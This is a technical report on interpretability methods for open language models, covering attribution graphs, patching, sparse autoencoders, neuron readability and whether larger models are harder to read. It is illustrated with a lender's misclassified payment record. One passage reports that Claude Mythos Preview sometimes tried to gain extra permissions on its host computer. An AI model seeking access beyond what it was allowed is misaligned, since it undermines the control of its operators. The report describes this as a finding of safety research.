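An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested one such hypothesis in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to "Austin".

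When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step. But the graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step account is incomplete.

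Lindsey and colleagues' method fixes the activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph predicts. Those responses provide very little evidence that the graph is right, so the team gives most weight to changes in the model's output.

In broader tests, the graphs agreed moderately with the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but their responses differed more in later layers, so an engineer should trust a short path more than a long one.

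The result also depends on how an engineer switches a part off. The engineer can set its activation to zero, to its average over other prompts, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. The activation may almost never be zero in normal use, so an error after zeroing could come from the unusual value itself. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* measures the effect as the drop in the margin divided by the original margin. If switching off a part lowers the margin on the "Eastfield" record from 2.7 to 0.9, the effect is 1.8/2.7, or 67%. An effect above 100% means that the wrong answer now scores higher than the right one.

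A feature's label can be misleading about the effect of suppressing it. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model sometimes tried to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. When researchers suppressed features that represented security risks and unsafe code, the model behaved more aggressively. Those features had apparently been helping it avoid risky actions.

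The lender could have the same problem. Suppressing the "consumer lender" feature might correct the Northway records but stop the model from recognising repayments to real lenders. In that case the feature is useful, and the fault is that "Northway" activates it.

A successful intervention does not show that the engineer has found the only cause. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) investigates why Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating items in a list. In the small E2B model, switching off the three layer-10 neurons that contributed most to the repetition reduced failures from 13 to 4 in 128 runs, so other neurons in the layer could evidently sustain the loop. Reversing the sign of one neuron and amplifying another removed all the failures, but the experiments did not identify a unique circuit. The edit selected for the 31-billion-parameter model changed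 1,062 neurons.

The last step is to test the explanation on new records, because one that works only for the pair of records used to find it is of little use in an audit. The lender should collect records with other savings banks, real loan companies and names the model has never mislabelled, and write down the expected result for each before running them. If the explanation is right, suppressing the feature should correct the records where a savings bank activates it and leave the labels of ordinary savings transfers unchanged.

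### Why Llama said 9.11 was larger than 9.8

In October 2024, the non-profit research lab Transluce used internal activations to investigate a well-known mistake. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger.

Transluce had first labelled all 458,752 neurons in the model's MLPs. The lab fine-tuned another model with 8 billion parameters to write the labels (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). On automated measures, the labels were about as good as those of a human expert. The lab then built an interface called Monitor, which groups the neurons that are active on a prompt and lets a user switch them off.

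For the number question, the groups included neurons associated with Bible verses and with the attacks of 11 September 2001. This suggested that the model may have treated the numbers as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September. The model gave the right answer when those neurons were set to zero. This is evidence that they contributed to the mistake, but it doesn't show what activated them or whether other parts of the model could produce the same error.

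Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, re-examined the mistake and found that it depended on the format of the prompt. At temperature zero, the model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format and right every time in a simpler one. Sandoval then patched activations from the successful format into the failing one:

| What Sandoval patched | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything at one layer, or at several neighbouring layers | Gibberish |
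| Only the MLP at layer 10 | No repair |
| Only attention at layer 9 or 11 | No repair |
| Only attention at layer 10 | Right answer every time |

Patching in the opposite direction made the successful format fail. Sandoval also tried steering eight neurons that were more active in the failing format, but this failed to correct the mistake. Sandoval used a different method from Transluce to choose the neurons, so this failure does not refute the earlier result.

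Of the five number pairs tested, only two produced the mistake, and the repair worked on one but failed on the other, 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but those trials repeated one prompt at temperature zero, so they add little evidence that the repair works more generally.

Parts of the paper also contradict each other. According to the main text, the repair needs at least eight even-numbered attention heads, but according to a figure caption, a single even-numbered head is enough. The question-and-answer prompt causes the error in the main text but is the one that works in the appendix. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the finding about layer 10 is promising but unconfirmed evidence about one pair of numbers.

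*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simpler explanation of such mistakes. The model splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so it compares 11 with 9. This may contribute, but some other factor must affect which pairs fail. The same explanation predicts errors on 8.7 and 8.12 and on 3.4 and 3.25, but in Sandoval's tests the model got both pairs right in both formats.

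Many models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have difficulty comparing numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested several open models of this size on pairs of numbers written in different notations. The best open model reached 70% accuracy, while GPT-4.1 exceeded 92%. Two of the open models almost always chose the second number, apparently because they were copying the example in the prompt. Swapping the order of the numbers would quickly reveal this fault without inspecting activations.

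Sandoval also gives error rates for six model families and sizes and concludes that the error rate does not vary consistently with model size. Those figures are hard to use because the paper describes ten runs per model with the same prompt but lists rates such as 95% and 25%, which ten runs cannot produce.

### Which tools exist for which models

An engineer can patch any model whose weights are available. The later steps need a sparse autoencoder or transcoder trained for that model, and few deployers would train their own.

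The broadest public set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders is Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues trained them for every layer of the models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each has from about 16,000 to 1 million features. There are separate versions for the base and chat models.

Full cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. For the three larger models, the closest substitute links features across four selected layers. Engineers can therefore build the most complete attribution graphs only for the two smallest models, which few deployers would choose for demanding work.

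Outside the Gemma family, Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for studying models' internals, lists tools for many widely used open models. Its catalogue in November 2026 included these:

| Model | Size group | Public tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million and 1 billion | Small | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Small | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer |
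| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Small | Sparse autoencoders; Transluce's neuron labels |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 and 3.5 | Small and mid-sized | Sparse autoencoders, including a set from Alibaba |
| Gemma 3, 12 and 27 billion | Mid-sized | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mid-sized | Sparse autoencoders |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | Mid-sized | A sparse autoencoder |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Mid-sized | A sparse autoencoder |

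The catalogue includes gpt-oss-20b but not the 120-billion-parameter version. It also lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the front page doesn't show which tools cover it. In November 2026, the platform added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

Neuronpedia can also display attribution graphs. An engineer who prefers to work locally can use *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that builds and displays a graph and lets the user test it by changing features. The program needs existing transcoders for the model, so it does not work on a model that has only a sparse autoencoder.

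Hosted tools can disappear, so a deployer that cites a feature in an audit file should keep its own copy of the feature dictionary. The interpretability company Goodfire retired its demonstration and API in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### What it costs to build and use them

Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion parameters across the tools. The tools therefore have more than 20 times as many parameters as the five Gemma 3 models they describe, which total about 44 billion.

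Cross-layer transcoders need much more compute as models get deeper, because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. A model with *L* layers therefore has *L*(*L* + 1)/2 pairs of layers to connect. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and 351 pairs, while Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 1,953 pairs.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $630 and $11,500, excluding storage, failed attempts and staff. The estimate for the larger model is 18 times higher, but it is also based on more features and three times as much training text, so model size explains only part of the difference.

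A bank could afford even the higher figure. Expert time may be the larger expense. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Cheaper methods are often enough to begin with. Ordinary transcoders or even single neurons can produce useful graphs, and work on the number-comparison case began with neurons.

### Methods that describe activations in words

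Several newer methods produce text without using a dictionary. An *activation verbaliser*, also known as an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training gives it activations and rewards correct statements about things such as the other model's hidden instructions or the text that model was reading. Given the activations at "Northway", it might write that the payee is a consumer lender.

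A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts. The first describes the activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description. It works on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, except that the information has to pass through text instead of a short list of features.

For each word, the *Jacobian lens* calculates how small changes to a layer's activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that word later, averaged over many prompts. This gives each word a direction. An engineer can compare the direction for "France", for example, with the activations on a new prompt. The method does not require a second language model.

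Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the lens on a question about the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The direction for "France" was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for another country, the answer changed to that country's currency. The lens can miss concepts that affect a computation without making the model more likely to use the corresponding word.

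Written descriptions of activations are hard to check, even though they are easy to read. An activation verbaliser is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, and it tends to guess when it lacks information. Its training may not have covered the fault in question. The lender should treat a description such as "the payee is a consumer lender" as a hypothesis and test it with patching and with different names.

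Outsiders can use all three approaches on open models, but none of them helps customers of closed models. Neuronpedia's public releases include Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and Jacobian lens. Anyone with a model's weights can also fine-tune a copy to describe the model's activations in words, an approach Barez and colleagues cover in their survey.

### How often the methods succeed

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter and, they say, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An engineer who had the same success rate and spent one to two hours on each graph would need four to eight hours, on average, for each satisfying explanation.

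The rate may differ for a deployer. Anthropic's team built the method and chose prompts that interested it, while a lender has to explain whichever output a customer disputes. The lender's prompts may also be much longer, which would make the graphs larger. But classifying a payment may involve fewer steps than many of the prompts Anthropic studied.

One reason tracing can fail is that the replacement model imitates the original imperfectly. Without corrections for a particular prompt, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text. The transcoder's average error was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

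A meaningful label is also weaker evidence of what the model learned than it seems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random parameters. The resulting features had automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A random network still receives real text, so a feature may just reflect a word in that text. The "consumer lender" label therefore needs support from an intervention before deployers can treat it as a description of something the model learned.

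Two dictionaries for the same model can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. If the "consumer lender" feature appears in only one dictionary, the engineer can still use it to predict the effect of an intervention but should be wary of calling it a natural unit of the model. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained with different seeds, so a deployer can run this check without training anything.

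For these reasons, failing to find a problem is much weaker evidence than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit.

### When the deployer has fine-tuned the model

Public interpretability tools are built for the model as its developer released it. If a lender fine-tunes that model on its own transactions, the parameters change, and a dictionary trained on the original model may no longer fit the fine-tuned model's activations.

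The available evidence suggests that many features survive moderate changes to a model. To make tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the dictionaries for the base models and trained them further on the chat models' own responses. They cite earlier work that moved a dictionary from a base model to its chat version without replacing a large share of its features. Fine-tuning on bank records is narrower than chat training, but it may create exactly the features that matter to the lender.

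The lender can measure the fit directly. It runs several thousand of its own records through the fine-tuned model and calculates the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here *x̄* is the average activation. A result of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average. The lender should also calculate it for the original model. Google's researchers mostly evaluated their dictionaries on text like the training data, so a poor score on both models would suggest that the problem is the bank records, not the fine-tuning. No agreed threshold separates a good dictionary from a bad one.

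As a second check, the engineer replaces the activations at layer 9 with the dictionary's reconstruction and reruns the model on the "Northway" record, which produced the disputed output. If the model now gives the correct label, the cause of the mistake was in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and the dictionary's features will not explain the error. The engineer would then have to train the dictionary further on the lender's records or work without it.

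Patching avoids this problem because it uses only the model's own activations. The fine-tuned model also has the same layers as the original, so the engineer can run the "Northway" record through both. If only the fine-tuned model makes the mistake, the lender's own training examples are the first place to look for the cause.

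## Whether larger models are harder to read

The lender has traced its mistake through one model, and it may wonder whether the work would have been easier in a smaller one. Many researchers would expect so. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, describes the standard assumption that larger models store information more redundantly, spread each computation over more components, and keep working when someone removes a part. "Harder to read" can mean four things, and researchers can measure each of them:

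- **How many parts there are.** More parameters mean more neurons and attention heads to examine.
- **How readable each part is.** A larger model learns more concepts, so one neuron might respond to more unrelated things.
- **How concentrated a circuit is.** A larger model has more room to spread a behaviour around and to develop backups.
- **How complete the account is.** A larger model has more that an engineer could leave unexplained.

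The usual view that larger models are harder to interpret holds up well for the number of parts, but much less well for readability and concentration. Completeness is a problem for models of every size.

### How many parts there are

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers developed some of their basic techniques on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, according to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose neurons Transluce labelled has more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only about 1.5 times as many neurons (458,752), and each of its neurons has more connections.

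A model does not need all its neurons for every token, so the lender also needs to know how many matter for each one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, they kept the neurons with the strongest activations, set the others to zero, and checked how much the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose. With 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts kept, or 7.8%, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

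That is one model of one size. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The post fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and reports how many neurons each model needs to stay within it. Four of the families consist of ordinary models without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
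|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every family, the larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total rose from about 37,000 neurons to 1.3 million.

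Differences between families can outweigh differences in size. The 2-billion-parameter Granite needed more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

The exact counts depend on the method. For the model Goodfire tested, inneratom-ai gets 18% instead of 7.8% when it includes the shared expert, which processes every token and was left untouched by Goodfire. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. The test is also slightly stricter for large models, because they usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms.

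None of this is enough to reverse the trend in Gemma 3. A deployer that switches to a larger model in the same family will have more neurons to read, both in total and on each token, though the number grows more slowly than the parameter count.

### Superposition and the case against it

Having more neurons would matter less if each one were easy to read. The main reason to doubt this is polysemanticity, the observation that one neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same thing, and the difference matters here because researchers now dispute the explanation more than the observation.

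Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts. A version with simple numbers puts the two activations on the axes of a graph and gives each concept a direction, with 72 degrees between neighbours. The network measures a concept by how far the activations point in its direction. When only "dog" is active, at strength 1, the readings are

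$$\cos 0^\circ = 1, \qquad \cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31, \qquad \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81$$

for "dog", its two neighbours and the two concepts further away. A threshold of 0.5 picks out "dog" correctly. Now suppose "dog" and "heart" are active together, two steps apart, with "apple" between them. "Dog" and "heart" each get a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while "apple" gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network would register an apple that isn't there.

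Superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (five concepts with two neurons, for example), works only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to read, since each responds to several concepts. Researchers who accept this picture train sparse autoencoders to recover the separate direction for each concept. But superposition need not make larger models harder to read, since they have more neurons as well as more concepts.

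In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. He had helped to establish the idea of superposition with a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

He thinks most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to new patterns related to the one it first detected. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step follows from the one before.

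The essay's best evidence about size comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with more recent architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large version has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Because the basic design stayed the same, this is a fairer test of size than comparing two unrelated models. But Cammarata judged the results himself, and language models may differ from image models.

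If language models behave the same way, a small model's neurons could be readable but respond to broad categories. The lender's small model might have one neuron for every kind of finance company, while a larger model has separate ones for payday lenders and savings banks. An engineer could label the small model's neuron correctly and find that its breadth caused the "Northway" mistake.

### How readable language models' neurons are

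Cammarata has also looked at two language models of very different sizes. He found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, his essay gives figures for neuron *poles* rather than whole neurons. A neuron in a recent model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign, or pole, can have its own meaning. Preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

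He holds that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. That would reverse the usual view that larger models are harder to read. The rise from 70% to 90% seems to support him, but the two percentages do not come from a controlled comparison.

The GPT-2 XL figure is for whole neurons, while the Qwen figure is for poles, of which each neuron has two. If a Qwen neuron's two poles were independent, 90% of poles having one job would mean that only 81% of neurons had one job at each pole (0.9 × 0.9), and those two jobs could be different.

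The models also differ in more than size. GPT-2 XL is years older, has an older kind of neuron, and learned from different training data. Cammarata's own work on InceptionV1 suggests that architecture can greatly change readability even when size stays the same, so architecture could account for the whole gap.

The standard for calling a neuron single-job is also loose. Cammarata says the share of such neurons depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one topic. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so a reader could count three topics or just one. He advises against relying on any single score.

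The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The Wilson interval for 70% of 500 neurons runs from about 66% to 74%. But that interval accounts only for sampling error, not for how another person would have judged the same neurons.

Some coverage made an even worse comparison, between the new figures and a much older one of 1.7%. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, met the project's threshold of capturing more than half the variance in a neuron's activations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is solid but overstated in places, points out that moving from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

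A proper test would have people label random samples of neurons from several sizes of model in one family, all trained on the same data, without knowing which model each neuron came from. The Pythia models would be suitable. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study of the 90% figure, but it may not compare model sizes.

### Replies and follow-up studies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

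Cammarata wrote that he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and that a companion paper would cover them in more detail. The companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, appeared on 10 November 2026. Its main results come from the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they are not evidence about models above 100 billion parameters.

Tigges and colleagues replace part of the essay's personal judgement with tests. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each one. A second model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy alternative, because even a description as vague as "finance" would separate bank records from it. Such a description would not help the lender distinguish a savings bank from a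 loan company.

A harder test used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones reversed 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100% is the most the test could reverse. The paper concludes that most neurons have one role or one dominant role, but that some are truly polysemantic.

inneratom-ai raises a complication for mixture-of-experts models such as this one. In two other models with experts, the neurons looked unusually selective, but mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The post has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

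Researchers outside Goodfire have also found support for using neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits directly. This could help most with larger open models, which have fewer public feature dictionaries.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the question is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by the usual test, which looks at inputs, but its output has one clear meaning. Transluce's automatic label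 for the neuron describes its inputs and does not mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so a fact can still be readable when it is spread across them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether readable neurons are useful. The neurons were chosen for what activates them and what they add to the model's computation. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

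These studies have weakened the case that neurons are unreadable in general, but none isolates the effect of size in language models. There is no good evidence that neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model are less readable than those in a 1-billion-parameter one. Cammarata's claim that they are more readable is plausible but untested.

### How concentrated a circuit is

An engineer who wants to explain one kind of mistake does not have to read every neuron. The work depends more on how many parts carry the behaviour, and Venkatesh tested whether that number rises with size. The study covers three sizes of Pythia and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters, on three tasks:

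- **Names.** In "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model should continue with "Mary".
- **Repeated sequences.** The model sees random tokens in which A is followed by B, then sees A again and should predict B. This is the job of the induction circuit.
- **Facts.** The model completes statements such as "The capital of France is".

For each task, Venkatesh switched off attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% damage. A low count suggests a concentrated circuit. Venkatesh made two counts for facts, one using facts that every model in the family got right and one using all the facts that the particular model got right.

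| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Shared facts | Model's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the repeated-sequence task, so it had no circuit there to break.

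In models of about the same size, it took 50 ablations to break recall of shared facts in the Pythia family and one in the Qwen2.5 family. For repeated sequences, it took 22 in Pythia and 6 in Qwen2.5.

Venkatesh attributes this to *grouped query attention*. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own query, key and value. In grouped query attention, several query heads share one key and one value, which saves memory when the model runs. If there are *h* query heads and *n* shared key-value heads, each shared head serves

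$$r = \frac{h}{n}$$

query heads. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 12 query heads and 2 shared heads in each layer, so *r* is 6. Switching off one shared head removes the values that all six query heads depend on, which creates a bottleneck that standard attention does not have.

That also makes the counts hard to compare. If each ablation in Qwen2.5 disables a shared head, it removes far more of the model than one ablation in Pythia does. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and therefore 56 shared heads, while the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384. As shares of those totals, the results look different:

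| Task | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 2 of 384 (0.5%) | 1 of 56 (1.8%) |
| Repeated sequences | 22 of 384 (5.7%) | 6 of 56 (10.7%) |
| Shared facts | 50 of 384 (13.0%) | 1 of 56 (1.8%) |

On this measure, Qwen2.5 is more concentrated only for facts. The raw count still matters because an engineer has fewer heads to inspect, but each head feeds six sets of queries that may be doing different things.

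The explanation also depends on the two families being otherwise alike, but Venkatesh acknowledges that they differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without grouping. The prompts differed too, with a sentence to complete for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen2.5.

### A head that every task may need

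The largest effects come from layer 0, the first layer. Switching off one shared head in that layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 cut accuracy on facts to 1.7%. In both this model and the 7-billion-parameter one, the most important head for the names task is also in layer 0.

Venkatesh reads this as a circuit that has collapsed into one bottleneck. But removing the head may instead corrupt the input to the rest of the model, because the head supplies values to half of the first layer's query heads, and every later layer works on what the first layer adds to the residual stream. If so, the effect of removing the head doesn't show that the head contains the circuit.

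As a control, Venkatesh switched off a randomly chosen head in a middle layer. This did no harm on the names task and sometimes helped, so the damage is not a general result of removing any head. But the control does not show that the layer-0 head is specific to names or facts. To show that, Venkatesh would have to switch off the layer-0 head and check that the model can still predict ordinary text. Patching in the head's activations from a similar prompt would be a less disruptive test, because the later layers would still receive realistic input.

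The smallest Qwen2.5 looks more like a model with separate circuits. Its most important head for names is in the last layer, and its most important head for facts is in layer 4. The paper is inconsistent about how concentrated the facts circuit is in this model. Breaking it took eight ablations according to the text, but one according to the table of results. The claim that recall changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends partly on this number.

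These circuits also include MLPs, which this experiment did not switch off. Earlier work that Venkatesh cites located factual associations in the MLPs, so an attention head could be necessary for recalling that Paris is the capital of France without containing that fact.

### What the circuit results show about size

Comparing sizes within each family avoids most of these problems, since the attention design stays the same. The results showed no simple trend. As Pythia models grew, the number of ablations needed went from 5 to 2 to 3 for names, and from 135 to 50 to 93 for shared facts. For the facts each model knew, the number fell from 135 to 4, but the larger models knew more facts, so they were also tested on different questions. In Qwen2.5, only repeated sequences needed more ablations in the larger models, and that number stayed at 6 between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

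The smallest Pythia model has only 144 attention heads, so it lost 94% of them before its recall of shared facts broke down. Its recall was spread about as widely across its heads as it could be. The 6.9-billion-parameter version lost 93 of its 1,024 heads, or 9%, before its recall broke down.

Venkatesh found that the same heads were most important for easy and hard facts in Qwen2.5, whereas the most important heads changed in the two larger Pythia models. This is one advantage of Qwen2.5 that could matter in an audit, because a lender monitoring a few heads for a known fault would want them to stay relevant when the records became more difficult. The difference is again between the two model families, not between large and small models. Venkatesh notes that most deployed frontier models already use grouped query attention or something similar. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 uses it too,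 so a buyer will often find it in both large and small models.

The study's models all have 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they are all small by this report's definition. There is less evidence about larger models, and it is older. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Venkatesh summarises their findings as mixed, since the standard techniques still worked at that size but the researchers only partly understood what the parts they had found represented. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, whom Venkatesh also cites, found that circuits in larger models were denser and harder to isolate.

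Up to 7 billion parameters, a model's size is a poor predictor of how concentrated its circuits are. Techniques for locating circuits have worked on at least one much larger model, but nobody has run a controlled comparison that deployers could use to judge what to expect at 70 or 400 billion parameters.

### How complete the account is

Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that detects pointed objects could have a quite different role when it is active together with another neuron.

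The figures for Qwen3-32B show how much a small percentage can leave out. Cammarata does not give the number of neurons. If the model has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons in each, the total is 1,638,400 neurons, or 3,276,800 poles:

| Cammarata's estimate | Share of poles | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% | about 2.95 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | about 229,000 |
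| Not yet understood | 2–4% | about 66,000 to 131,000 |

The conclusion does not depend much on the exact layout. Gemma 3 27B, which is slightly smaller, has about 1.33 million neurons by inneratom-ai's figures, so 2–4% of its poles would be 53,000 to 107,000. The smallest Gemma 3 model has only about 74,000 poles in total.

A larger model can have a smaller percentage of units without one main meaning and still have more of them in total. In GPT-2 XL, 30% of the neurons, or about 92,000, lack one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, 10% of the poles do, or about 328,000. The two counts are only roughly comparable because the units differ, but readability would have to improve very quickly with size to keep the number of such units from growing.

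For a single disputed output, the remainder in the whole model matters less than the remainder in the relevant circuit. Suppose that 3% of poles are not understood and that they are scattered at random. The chance that an engineer understands every pole in a circuit of *k* poles is

$$P = 0.97^k$$

which is 74% for 10 poles, 22% for 50 and 0.2% for 200. Poles that nobody understands may well cluster in particular layers or kinds of computation, so the real chances could be higher or lower. Still, a concentrated circuit in a large model could be easier to explain completely than a diffuse one in a small model.

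A pole may also be only partly understood. When Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons from their descriptions, more than a quarter of the recoverable effect was still missing. They mostly studied strong activations, because weak ones had little effect on the loss. But loss is an average over a lot of text, so a 2.9% rise could come from tiny changes everywhere or large changes in a few places. The lender's disputed records are likely to be unusual cases, so the average may not reflect the effect on them.

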